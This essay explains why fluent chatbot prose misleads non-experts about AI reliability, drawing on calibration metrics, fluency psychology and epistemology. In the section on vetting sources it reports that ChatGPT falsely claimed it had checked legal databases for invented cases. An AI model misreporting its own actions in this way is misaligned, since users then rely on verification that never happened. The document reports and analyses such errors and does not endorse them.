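# How fluent conversation distorts lay judgments of AI capability

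## Fluency, capability and what a calibrated judgment is

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. Today's chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), systems that learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. People who are not AI specialists mostly judge these systems by talking to them, so their beliefs about AI depend largely on how the conversation went.

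A tenant who has never studied law asks a chatbot how long a landlord may keep a deposit. Within seconds, the chatbot writes three clear paragraphs that give a deadline of thirty days, go through the exceptions and offer to draft a letter. Checking the deadline would mean doing the work the tenant hoped to avoid, so the tenant has to decide how far to believe it mostly from how well the answer is written. Whether good prose is a reason to believe the answer depends on how the system came to write it.

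### How an LLM learns to write

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers train an LLM in stages. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples and typically learns to predict each word from the words before it. The resulting "base model" has picked up the patterns of language and a great deal of information. Post-training then adjusts it. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's outputs, and training makes the kinds of outputs they prefer more likely. Another method, which developers use for mathematics and code, rewards answers that a program can verify.

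Language models learn good form from prediction much more dependably than they learn facts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace the difference to whether the text contains a pattern to learn. Spelling follows patterns that recur everywhere, so models seldom misspell. A private person's birthday follows no pattern, so a million other birthdays do not help a model predict it. But the model has learned what a sentence about a birthday looks like, and it can fill in a date. They prove that a base model's error rate on such arbitrary facts should be at least about the share of them that occur only once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays occur once, the base model can be expected to get at least about a fifth of them wrong, even when the training text contains no mistakes.

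In May 2025, for example, the same researchers asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". DeepSeek and Llama gave two other titles and placed the work at Harvard in 2005 and at MIT in 2007. All three titles were plausible for a computer scientist, but no answer had the right title or the right year. Those models are old now, and a chatbot with web access would have a good chance of finding the title. The problem is smaller but remains. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence up to December 2025, still lists text free of false statements among the things that systems cannot produce with very high reliability.

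Post-training could in principle teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". A model with a one-in-ten chance of guessing correctly gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Human raters add to the pressure because they tend to prefer responses that agree with them, as *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes.

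Researchers disagree about whether such errors are unavoidable. That overview cites a proof that no LLM can avoid them on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues counter that a system could easily avoid them by answering only from a fixed database and a calculator and otherwise saying that it does not know. Whoever is right, the tenant has the same difficulty, because the same process produces correct and incorrect deadlines in the same style.

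### Four things the tenant may be judging

The tenant asked about thirty days but may draw wider conclusions from the answer. The tenant may be judging whether this answer is true, how reliable the system is (how often it gets questions of this kind right), how capable it is (what it can do on a kind of task at all), or whether it understands tenancy law. People can easily move from one of these judgments to another without noticing, and they can be right about one and wrong about another.

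Suppose the chatbot answers nine in ten questions about deposits correctly, and the tenant knows this and believes its answer of thirty days. If that answer is one of the wrong ones, the tenant holds a false belief despite having judged the chatbot's reliability correctly. A neighbour who catches the error and decides that chatbots are hopeless at law is right about the answer but underestimates the chatbot.

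Capability and reliability come apart in a similar way, and there are good measurements of how far. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. They ran every task five times under the same conditions. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it consistently. Simple arithmetic shows how much room this leaves for misjudgment. An agent with a 70% chance of success on each independent attempt will succeed at least once in five attempts 99.8% of the time, and in all five only 17% of the time. Someone who sees one success may correctly conclude that the agent can do the task and then wrongly count on it tomorrow. Someone who sees one failure may write off a system that usually succeeds. (Rabanser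 and colleagues use "reliability" more broadly than it is used here, to cover consistency, robustness to rewording, predictable failure and limits on harm. On that broader measure two years of model releases brought only small gains, while accuracy rose quickly.)

Users also can't infer much about a system's capability on one task from its capability on another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current capabilities "jagged" because systems match experts on hard examinations and fail at some basic tasks. A single conversation samples only a few of these capabilities, so it can lead a user to overestimate or underestimate the system. According to the same report, systems could not reliably pass professional licensing exams in law and medicine when ChatGPT launched, about three years earlier, and leading systems now do. ChatGPT already wrote smooth English at its launch, so a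 person who judged it by its prose would have overestimated it then. That person could also easily miss how much systems have improved since, because their prose has changed far less than their underlying capabilities.

Understanding is the hardest of the four to pin down. Mahowald, Blank and Tenenbaum (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, separate formal linguistic competence, a command of the rules and patterns of a language, from functional linguistic competence, which is understanding and using language in the world. In humans the two depend on different neural mechanisms. *Large Language Models* (2023), a paper on whether such systems understand anything, describes how people with aphasia, a language disorder, can have limited formal competence and still compose music or solve logic puzzles. Mahowald and colleagues judged the LLMs of early 2023 surprisingly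 good at the formal part and "spotty" at the functional part. The second judgment is now badly out of date, given the exam results since. The distinction still holds, and it leaves open whether strong performance amounts to understanding. That question matters very little for the tenant, since a pocket calculator gives correct sums even though, on any ordinary view, it understands nothing.

### Three senses of fluency

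The word "fluency" also has several meanings. A text has linguistic fluency when it is grammatical, coherent and apt. Processing fluency is the reader's sense of how easy the text is to take in. The three paragraphs on deposits have the same linguistic fluency whoever reads them, but a housing lawyer will find them easier to take in than the tenant will. Pale grey type would make them harder to read without changing the words. Causes outside the text can also affect processing fluency. For example, furrowing one's brow can make a task seem harder.

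The difference matters because findings about one may not apply to the other. *Relative Processing Fluency*, an article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, reports that the effects of ease on judgment depend less on how easy something feels than on how much that feeling differs from what the person expected. A user who has read hundreds of smooth chatbot answers expects the next one to be smooth, so even a very well-written answer may produce no noticeable feeling of ease.

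Conversational polish is fluent language combined with quick, tailored, courteous and responsive replies. An encyclopedia article has only the fluency. The offer to draft a letter is polish, and it carries no information about the deadline. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) name follow-up questions, expressions of empathy and a confident tone among the features that can make a system seem competent and trustworthy. They argue that users can mistake stylistic polish for reliability. Theirs is a position paper that draws on other people's experiments, so this claim is better read as a hypothesis about users than as a measurement.

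### Calibration and discrimination

To say that users misjudge a system, one needs a standard for judging well. Researchers use two, and they measure different things.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right. In the standard example, given by Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 80 of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. The definition applies both to a person's confidence in a chatbot's answers and to a model's confidence in its own. Calibration describes groups of answers, and Brom and Weigang (2026) stress in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* that it implies nothing about any single one. If the tenant is 90% sure of the thirty-day deadline and it turns out to be wrong, that alone does not show poor calibration. One would have to check all the answers to which the tenant gave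 90%.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Zero is perfect.

Discrimination is the ability to give correct answers higher confidence than incorrect ones. Its usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC, sometimes AUROC). One pairs every correct answer with every incorrect answer and counts how often the correct one received the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half. With $N_R$ right answers, $N_W$ wrong ones, confidence $C$, and $I$ equal to 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise:

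$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{N_R N_W}\sum_{i=1}^{N_R}\sum_{j=1}^{N_W}\Bigl[I(C_i > C_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,I(C_i = C_j)\Bigr]$$

A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) applies both measures to people's confidence in chatbot answers.

A small example shows how the two can differ. A chatbot gets six of ten questions right. User A finds all ten answers equally convincing and gives each a 90% chance of being right. User B gives the six right answers a 70% chance and the four wrong ones a 40% chance.

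All of A's answers fall into one bin, with an average confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.60, so A's ECE is 0.30. There are 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, all ties, so A's AUC is 12/24 = 0.5. B's answers fall into two bins. The upper bin has a confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 1, a gap of 0.30, and the lower bin has a confidence of 0.40 and an accuracy of 0, a gap of 0.40. B's ECE is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.34, slightly worse than A's. But B's confidence is higher for the right answer in all 24 pairs, so its AUC is 1.

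| | Confidence in the 6 right answers | Confidence in the 4 wrong answers | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 90% | 90% | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| User B | 70% | 40% | 0.34 | 1 |
| User C | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.5 |

B is better off than A, because B can look up the four low-rated answers and leave the rest alone, whereas A has no reason to check any one answer before another. User C, who gives everything 60%, has an ECE of zero but is no better able than A to choose what to check, because C knows how often the chatbot is right but not which answers are right. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026), which calls discrimination "metacognitive sensitivity", draws the same contrast for confidence scores that a model reports. Poor calibration leads a user to misread the score, while a score with zero sensitivity doesn't help the user tell right answers from wrong ones.

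Another weakness of ECE is that it depends on the choice of bins. If all of B's answers go into a single bin, the average confidence is 0.58 and the accuracy is 0.60, so the ECE drops from 0.34 to 0.02. This happens because B's excess doubt about the right answers cancels B's excess trust in the wrong ones. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. It reflects both calibration and discrimination. B scores 0.12, C 0.24 and A 0.33, which matches the common-sense ranking.

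Calibration and discrimination can also diverge when researchers score AI systems' confidence in their own answers. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) tested the model Microsoft-Decision-1 on specialty examination questions and diagnostic cases. The model was markedly overconfident (ECE 0.331) but separated its correct answers from its incorrect ones fairly well (AUC 0.811). Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on their customer-service benchmark but not on a benchmark of general assistant tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

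But the tenant sees none of these numbers. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) reviews studies in which a model's internal probabilities separate right from wrong answers better than the confidence it states in words. Some of the information the tenant needs is in the model but missing from its written answer.

The prose could make up the loss only if it differed between right and wrong answers. If all ten answers read equally well, a reader who judges by the writing will give all ten the same confidence and have an AUC of 0.5, whether that confidence is 90% or 20%. A general warning to trust chatbots less might lower such a reader's confidence from A's 90% to C's 60%. The ECE would fall to zero, but the reader would be no better at picking out the four wrong answers.

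## The fluency heuristic in psychology

A heuristic is a rule of thumb, and psychologists use "fluency heuristic" in two senses. In the first, a person compares two things and picks whichever comes to mind faster. In the second, a feeling of ease makes a statement seem truer or a name more familiar, often without the person noticing. The second sense applies to the tenant who reads three smooth paragraphs about deposits. Researchers who study the first sense have measured how often ease leads people to the right answer, which researchers who study the second mostly haven't done.

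### Picking whichever comes to mind faster

A student in Basel who doesn't know the populations of Dallas and Tulsa, but recognises "Dallas" at once and "Tulsa" only after a moment, can sensibly guess that Dallas is larger. In *Fluency Heuristic*, Hertwig, Herzog and colleagues (2008) state the general rule that a person who recognises two objects should infer that the one they retrieve from memory more fluently has the higher value on the criterion in question. If the person recognises only one, the simpler rule is to pick that one.

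The rule depends on a chain of correlations. Newspapers write more about large cities than small ones, and people recognise a name faster the more often they have encountered it, so they tend to recognise the names of larger cities faster. Schooler and Hertwig (2005) had already used a computer model of human memory to show that this could work in principle. The underlying idea goes back to memory research by Jacoby and Dallas (1981) and Jacoby and Brooks (1984), in which people take easy processing as a sign that they have seen something before.

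To test the chain, Hertwig and colleagues showed names to 160 students and timed how quickly they pressed a key to indicate whether they had heard of each one. The names came from lists of 118 US cities, 100 German companies, 106 music artists, 50 athletes and 100 billionaires. The researchers then took pairs of names that a student recognised and counted how often the faster one really had more inhabitants, revenue, record sales or money. With $R_f$ pairs in which the faster name scored higher and $W_f$ pairs in which it scored lower, the validity of fluency is

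$$v_f = \frac{R_f}{R_f + W_f}$$

The researchers left out pairs whose times differed by less than 100 milliseconds, because people can barely notice a difference that small. As with the AUC, a validity of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Validity ranged from 0.58 for companies and music artists to 0.66 for cities, so ease was only weakly informative. Validity tended to be higher when the difference in speed was large.

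Another 80 students then judged which member of each pair scored higher. Someone who ignores ease will still agree with the rule fairly often, because both are right more often than not. Hertwig and colleagues therefore calculated how much agreement to expect by coincidence.

| What students compared | Faster name really scored higher | Students chose the faster name | Expected by coincidence |
|---|---|---|---|
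| US cities (population) | 67% | 74% | 59% |
| German companies (revenue) | 60% | 63% | 53% |
| Music artists (record sales) | 56% | 68% | 52% |

Students' choices matched the rule more often than chance would explain in all three cases. They also seem to have relied on ease about as much for music artists as for cities, even though it was a decent guide for cities and barely better than guessing for artists.

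People usually know more about the cities whose names they recognise quickly, so choosing those cities doesn't by itself show that ease of recognition caused the choice. Hertwig and colleagues therefore artificially made some names easier to recognise. Fifty students judged whether city names had an odd or even number of syllables, then judged which of two cities was larger. They chose the city from the syllable task 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Students who remembered the syllable list better seemed less affected, though the evidence for that trend was weak (p = 0.06, one-tailed).

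### How a feeling of ease becomes a judgment

The syllable experiment illustrates most of the mechanism that fluency researchers propose. In a review, Schwarz et al. (2021) describe this mechanism, which begins with a feeling of ease. Clear print, a familiar accent, knowledge of the subject and an earlier encounter with the same sentence all make processing easier, and the ease feels much the same whatever its source. It is also mildly pleasant. Winkielman and Cacioppo (2001) recorded more activity in the smiling muscles when a helpful cue made a degraded drawing easier to recognise.

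People notice the feeling of ease more readily than its cause, so they tend to attribute it to whatever they are judging. They take the same ease as a sign that a word had appeared before or that it stayed on the screen longer, depending on which the experimenter asks about.

People judging whether a claim is true may consider whether it fits what they know, whether it is coherent, whether its source is credible, whether others agree and whether there is evidence for it. They can think through these questions, or they can rely on how easy the claim is to process, because a claim that fails one of these tests is usually harder to process. For example, people read less smoothly when a sentence contradicts what they believe.

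The effect shrinks or disappears when people notice where the feeling came from. Novemsky and colleagues (2007) found that hard-to-read text stopped influencing people's judgments and choices once they realised that the font caused the difficulty. Conversely, people who recall something easily despite supposedly distracting music give that ease extra weight.

The ease with which thoughts come to mind can even outweigh their content. In one common experiment, people list either a few or many examples of their own assertive behaviour. Those who list many have more evidence that they are assertive, but they find the task harder and rate themselves as less assertive. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2018) reviewed 263 experiments that used this general method. People rely less on ease and more on content when the topic matters to them or when they want to be accurate. Noah and colleagues (2018) repeated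 several fluency experiments with and without privacy and found that people also rely less on ease when they feel observed. Most people consult a chatbot alone, the condition in which the usual effects appeared.

### Repetition, print and rhyme

Repetition produces the best-established effect of this kind on belief. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) gave college students lists of sixty plausible statements on three occasions, two weeks apart, and asked them to rate from one to seven how confident they were that each was true. The average rating of the twenty statements that appeared on every list rose from 4.2 to 4.6 to 4.7, while ratings of new statements stayed steady. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. In a meta-analysis of 70 studies, Dechêne and colleagues (2010) estimated its size at 0.49 standard deviations, a medium effect by the standards of psychology.

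Repeating a false claim, such as that the Atlantic is the largest ocean, makes people more likely to accept it even if they know that the Pacific is larger. Jalbert and colleagues (2021) weakened this effect by warning people beforehand that some of the statements would be false, but the same warning made no detectable difference when given after people had read the statements.

A tenant who asks a chatbot about deposits has probably never read its exact sentence before, but a claim can become more believable without being repeated. Zhang and Schwarz (2020) found that people are more likely to believe a new claim if it consists of word combinations that are common in the language. LLMs learn to produce likely sequences of words, so their sentences may gain some credibility in this way whether or not they are true. This is an inference from how the models work, and Zhang and Schwarz's experiments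 don't establish it.

If repetition makes statements seem truer by making them easier to process, then clearer print should have the same effect. Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested this in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* by showing 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a white background. Some were in blue or red, and others were in colours that were harder to see, such as yellow. Students judged the highly visible statements true more often than chance and the others at about chance. The effect was 0.13 standard deviations, roughly a quarter the size of the repetition effect.

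The effect of perceptual fluency on truth judgments may be smaller still. *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments* describes two online studies in which neither colour contrast nor a sudden switch from hard to easy print affected truth judgments, although earlier work had suggested that the surprise of such a switch was what mattered. People read the high-contrast statements faster, so the contrast did make them easier to read. After combining their data with published studies, the researchers concluded that the effect may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

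Hansen and Wänke (2010) reported that concrete wording makes statements seem truer. Henderson found no clear evidence of this when retesting it in a Registered Report, a type of study in which a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect the data. The standardised effect was 0.08 among 246 people tested in person and 0.11 among 220 people tested online. Both effects were smaller than in the original study, and both confidence intervals included zero.

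Repetition effects have held up across many kinds of material, so these failures do not undermine the whole theory. The kind of ease may matter. In an influential review, Alter and Oppenheimer (2009) argued that different sources of ease affect judgment in much the same way. Wänke and Undorf (2024) challenge this in *The Divided Tribes of Fluency*, reporting that conceptual fluency, the ease of grasping a meaning, affects truth judgments more than perceptual fluency, the ease of seeing or hearing the words. If they are right, the disappointing results for print colour are a limited guide to chatbots, whose well-organised prose mainly makes ideas easier to follow.

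People tend to judge a saying as more accurate when it rhymes, which psychologists call the rhyme-as-reason effect. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000) asked some people to rate the accuracy of rhyming sayings, such as "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals", and others to rate versions that meant almost the same thing but didn't rhyme, such as one ending in "unmasks". The rhyming versions got higher ratings, but the advantage shrank when the researchers told participants to distinguish the poetic form from the content. This could happen if people had mistaken the ease of processing a rhyme for accuracy, or if they had taken its beauty as a sign of truth, and the experiment doesn't settle which explanation is correct.

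### When ease is a good guide

Relying on ease may be reasonable outside the laboratory, where ease may well be connected to truth. In most of these experiments, the researchers deliberately broke any such connection. Greifeneder, Bless and Scholl (2013) ask whether people would have come to rely on fluency so often if it generally misled them. Wänke and Hansen (2015) also suggest that the habit may be rational, because ease reflects the structure of the environment. The evolutionary argument is weak on its own, since a habit can outlive the conditions that made it useful. Wänke and Hansen's claim about the environment is more promising because researchers can test it.

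Ease of processing helps people judge whether a statement is true only if true statements feel easy more often than false ones do. Suppose that 80 of 100 statements are true, and that 60% of the true ones feel easy but only 30% of the false ones do. Then 54 statements feel easy, and 89% of those are true, compared with 70% of the 46 that feel hard. Ease is therefore a useful cue. But if 60% of the false statements also feel easy, then 48 of the 60 easy statements are true. That is 80%, the same as for the whole set, so ease no longer helps a person decide what to believe.

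Unkelbach (2007) showed that people can change how they interpret ease of processing. When experimenters pair an easy-to-read format with falsehood over many trials, participants start to judge statements in that format as false. On this view, ease normally makes statements seem true because people have learned to associate ease with truth. This suggests that chatbot users who keep finding errors in fluent answers might learn to give fluency less weight. However, Silva and colleagues (2016) found that the learned association did not reliably carry over to other sources of ease, and Schwarz suspects that it doesn't last beyond the experiment. Chatbot users also often lack the feedback needed to learn this, because nobody marks the chatbot's answers as right or wrong.

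Little evidence exists on how well ease guides judgments in ordinary life. Hertwig and colleagues found hardly any systematic measurements, and two other fluency researchers they consulted agreed. Their own figures of 0.58 to 0.66 come from lists they chose because they expected ease to be a good guide there, so typical figures could be lower.

Fluency can also help cause the success it seems to predict. Alter and Oppenheimer (2006) found that newly listed shares with pronounceable ticker symbols, such as KAR, outperformed those with unpronounceable symbols, such as RDO. A $1,000 investment in the pronounceable group would have earned $85.35 more on the first day of trading. After a year the advantage had fallen to $20.25, presumably because investors had better information.

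Because chatbot prose has a uniform style, how easily an answer reads is probably a poor guide to whether it is correct. A housing lawyer may still stumble over a wrong deadline because it conflicts with what the lawyer knows, but a tenant without that knowledge has no such reason to stumble. Ease of reading should therefore be most useful as a cue to people who already know the subject, who are also the people who least need the chatbot's answer.

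### From statements to speakers

The tenant may also draw conclusions about the system that wrote the paragraphs. The evidence here is thinner, and the best-known study concerns human writers. In a poll that Rauchway quotes in *How 'not' To Get An A*, most of 110 Stanford undergraduates admitted to having made their writing more complex in order to seem smarter. In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, Oppenheimer (2006) tested whether this works by using a thesaurus to replace simple words with needlessly long ones and asking readers to judge the author's intelligence. One experiment used three versions of personal statements for graduate school (Psychology in Action, *MythBusters*) and 71 student raters (Neatorama, 2009). Across three experiments, more complex texts made their authors seem less intelligent. If the same holds for chatbots, plain, readable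 answers like those the tenant received should make a system look more intelligent than pompous ones would.

Speech that is easy to process has similar effects. Lev-Ari and Keysar (2010) found that people believe speakers more when their accents are easy to understand. Newman and Schwarz (2018) varied the audio quality of scientists' conference talks and radio interviews. With better sound, the scientists seemed smarter and their research topics more important, although audio quality is not evidence about either.

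How easy a name is to process also affects people's judgments. In ten experiments on eBay sellers, Silva and colleagues (2017) found that people trusted sellers with easy screen names more. The effect was about as large as that of the seller's reputation rating, even though the rating is actual evidence about the seller. But findings about names have not always replicated. Song and Schwarz (2009) found that people judged invented food additives more harmful when their names were hard to pronounce. Bahník and Vranka (2017) got the same result with the original names but not with new ones. Schwarz points out that some of the new names were misspelled names of real medicines, which might still have looked familiar. This could explain part of the failure. Even so, an effect that depends on which names are tested is weak evidence for a general rule.

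A text that is hard to read can even make the person it describes seem more skilled. Thompson and Ince (2013) found that people thought more highly of a service provider's skill when they read about the service in a hard-to-read font. The service seemed more demanding, so the provider seemed more expert. The same feeling of difficulty lowered opinions of Oppenheimer's writers and raised opinions of the service provider, depending on what readers took it to mean.

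Ease can also distort people's judgment of how much they have learned. In *Does Processing Fluency Really Matter for Metacognition in Actual Learning Situations?*, Serra describes laboratory studies in which learners rate their knowledge higher when the material feels easy, even when that feeling doesn't predict their test scores. Serra questions whether such effects are worth worrying about in real lessons. If they do occur there, a person who reads a clear explanation from a chatbot could overestimate their grasp of the subject, even if every sentence was true.

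Unkelbach and Greifeneder (2013) list people's ability among the judgments that fluency influences, along with liking, fame, truth and the value of companies. But most of the experiments on belief concern a single statement, and those on speakers mostly measure trust or a general impression of intelligence. The tenant has to judge more specifically whether this system can do legal research and how often it gets the law right. A reader might also reach such a judgment without any feeling of ease, by reasoning that anyone who writes so well about tenancy law must have studied it. Noticing why the text was easy to read would not correct that inference, because it comes from experience with human writers.

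## The inference from good language to competence

A tenant who decides that a chatbot must know tenancy law, because it writes about it so well, is relying on a short argument:

1. Among people, good language on a subject usually goes with knowledge of the subject.
2. This system uses good language about tenancy law.
3. So this system probably knows tenancy law.

The second premise is true, and the first is roughly true, since people tend to pick up the language of a subject while learning it. But the conclusion also requires language and knowledge to go together in chatbots as they do in people, and this premise is weak. A law student learns to write about deposits by reading statutes and cases, but an LLM can learn to write about deposits without learning the deadline, as the birthday example showed. Even if the system is competent in tenancy law, its answer of thirty days may be wrong,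 since experts make mistakes too.

Writing in The Conversation, the language researchers Mahowald and Ivanova (2022) explain why people don't notice the missing premise. Nearly every sentence people have read came from a human mind. They automatically infer a speaker's goals and beliefs from the speaker's words, and they do the same when the words come from a program. Mahowald and Ivanova asked GPT-3, an early LLM, to continue a sentence about peanut butter and pineapples, and it wrote that the sweet and savoury flavours complement each other. When they asked why peanut butter and feathers taste great together, it wrote just as fluently that both have a nutty flavour. GPT-3 is long obsolete, but the two answers show that writing can be equally fluent whether its content is sensible or absurd.

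The first premise also has problems. Mahowald and Ivanova point out that people often judge speakers with foreign accents or stutters to be less intelligent, which is the same inference in reverse. Their article describes the mistake but doesn't measure how often readers of chatbot answers make it.

### How much a fluent answer is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much the missing premise matters. Let $R$ mean that an answer is right, $W$ that it is wrong and $F$ that it is fluent. A reader who starts with some probability $P(R)$ and then sees that the answer is fluent should move to

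$$P(R \mid F) = \frac{P(F \mid R)\,P(R)}{P(F \mid R)\,P(R) + P(F \mid W)\,P(W)}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that human writers on a technical subject are fluent 90% of the time when they are right and 30% of the time when they are wrong. Suppose also that a chatbot is fluent 99% of the time when it is right and 97% when it is wrong.

| Probability before reading | After a fluent answer, using the human figures | After a fluent answer, using the chatbot figures |
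|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.505 |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

A reader who starts at 0.50 and treats the chatbot like a human writer ends up at 0.75, even though the evidence supports almost no change. The reader updates correctly but uses figures that are reasonable only for human writers.

In the second row, the chatbot is right 95% of the time and the reader knows it. The reader now overshoots by only three percentage points, so this kind of overestimation shrinks as models improve. But fluency still barely helps the reader pick out the wrong answers, 97% of which are fluent. A reader who goes by fluency has an AUC of 0.80 with the human figures but only 0.51, barely above guessing, with the chatbot figures, whether the chatbot is right 50% or 95% of the time.

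If this chatbot gave a clumsy answer, the probability that the answer was right would fall from 0.50 to 0.25. But only 2% of its answers would be clumsy, so the reader would rarely get this warning.

### Other ways of vetting a source

In *On trusting chatbots*, the philosopher Magnus (2025) considers five other ways people decide whether to believe something they read online and argues that each works badly for chatbots.

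The Bayesian example describes judging by style. Magnus borrows a distinction from Collins and Evans (2007) between interactional expertise, which is proficiency in the language of a subject, and contributory expertise, which is closer to real authority in it. Some people can talk glibly about a subject they don't understand, but the two kinds of expertise usually go together in people. With chatbots, proficiency in the language is no longer a sign of real authority.

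People also rely on authority. Magnus argues that a chatbot can't be an authority because it has a model of how people talk but no separate model of the world. In 2023, a judge fined two lawyers who had cited court opinions that ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked whether the cases were real, and ChatGPT replied that it had checked legal databases, which it couldn't do.

A reader can instead ask whether the content is plausible. This works better for rejecting answers than for accepting them, since many false answers are plausible. When ChatGPT told Magnus that the "James-Rudner-Douglas thesis" was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, the name alone showed that this was wrong. But Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues report in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models* that ChatGPT dated the Mona Lisa to 1802 when one of them asked in March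 2023. Someone who knew little about Leonardo could easily have believed it.

Another method is to test the source on a subject the reader already knows and, if it does well, trust it on the rest. Magnus calls this "calibration", in a non-statistical sense. It works for ordinary sources because it would be a coincidence if their knowledge ran out exactly where the reader's does. But ChatGPT gave Magnus a pretty good explanation of inductive risk, a well-known topic in the philosophy of science, and then got the closely related James-Rudner-Douglas thesis flatly wrong.

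Finally, a reader can compare several sources. Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots adds little, and that a reader who will consult traditional sources anyway has little need of a chatbot.

Some of this is out of date. Magnus finished revising the paper in May 2024, and chatbots with web search are now sometimes better than the alternatives. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026) described an experiment, run with the news-rating company NewsGuard, on false stories spread by foreign states. The chatbots mostly challenged the stories and did better than search engines, although the AI summaries at the top of search results did worse. The claim that a chatbot has no model of the world is also much more controversial than the claim about style, which only requires that wrong answers read like right ones.

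### Epistemia

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) raises the broader concern that plausible language takes the place of evaluating whether something is true, a condition for which it coins the word "epistemia". The person feels that they know something without having judged it.

They begin by contrasting search engines, which return documents for the reader to compare, with chatbots, which return one finished answer. They then compare human judgment with LLM text generation at seven stages and find a "fault line" at each. For example, they argue that people can notice when they are unsure and suspend judgment, whereas LLMs have no such self-monitoring and always have to produce something. They conclude that an LLM cannot form or test beliefs, so a reader who accepts its answer is accepting something nobody has evaluated.

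They distinguish epistemia from automation bias, the habit of using a system's output in place of one's own checking. They say automation bias presupposes a system that could in principle deserve trust, and they deny that LLMs are such systems. They also say that epistemia doesn't depend on error rates and would persist even if every answer were accurate.

The thesis combines a claim about machines with a claim about readers. The paper calls epistemia an architectural phenomenon rather than a psychological quirk, but Quattrociocchi's Scientific American article, *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, calls it "a flaw in people's interpretation" of the models. In an experiment the article describes, 50 people and six LLMs rated the credibility of news sources. The models often reached similar conclusions to the people, but they justified them with patterns in language, while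 the people referred to outside facts and past events. This is evidence about how models make judgments, but it doesn't show that people who read a model's answer stop making their own.

The claim about machines also looks too strong. Steyvers and Peters review evidence that models' internal probabilities can help separate right answers from wrong ones.

Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, accept the warning about readers but object to the comparison behind it. They argue that Quattrociocchi and colleagues compare a human who has the support of other people, instruments and institutions with a model that has none. A telescope doesn't perceive as a person does, yet astronomers gain knowledge with it because they can check and interpret what it shows. Cabitza and Colombo therefore want to judge the whole practice of using the model, including who verifies the output. Whatever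 goes on inside the chatbot, a tenant who looks up the deadline in the statute is using a sound practice, and one who doesn't may not be.

This also suggests a limit on the claim that epistemia is harmful even when the answers are accurate. Magnus mentions believing a shop's website when it lists an item as out of stock. Hardly anyone would call that a failure of judgment. Skipping evaluation matters mainly when some of the answers are wrong and the reader can't tell which.

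### When the conclusion is true anyway

The best objection is that the tenant's conclusion is often true. By late 2026, AI systems had proved famous theorems. Someone who chatted with a leading system and concluded that it was extremely capable would have been closer to the truth than someone who dismissed it as a generator of plausible text. If nearly every fluent chatbot is now capable, inferring capability from fluency will usually give the right answer.

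The record of these systems is a good reason to start with a high opinion of them. Their prose adds little evidence, because much weaker chatbots already wrote smoothly when ChatGPT launched. In the Bayesian example, the reader moves from the first row to the second because of the record.

A high opinion of AI in general is also a poor guide to how well it does particular tasks. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they see "a growing chasm" between its performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

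Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes a similar pattern in findings from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but when it asked models to design new AI evaluations, its researchers judged none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning may explain much of the gap, since it is easier to apply when a program can check the answer.

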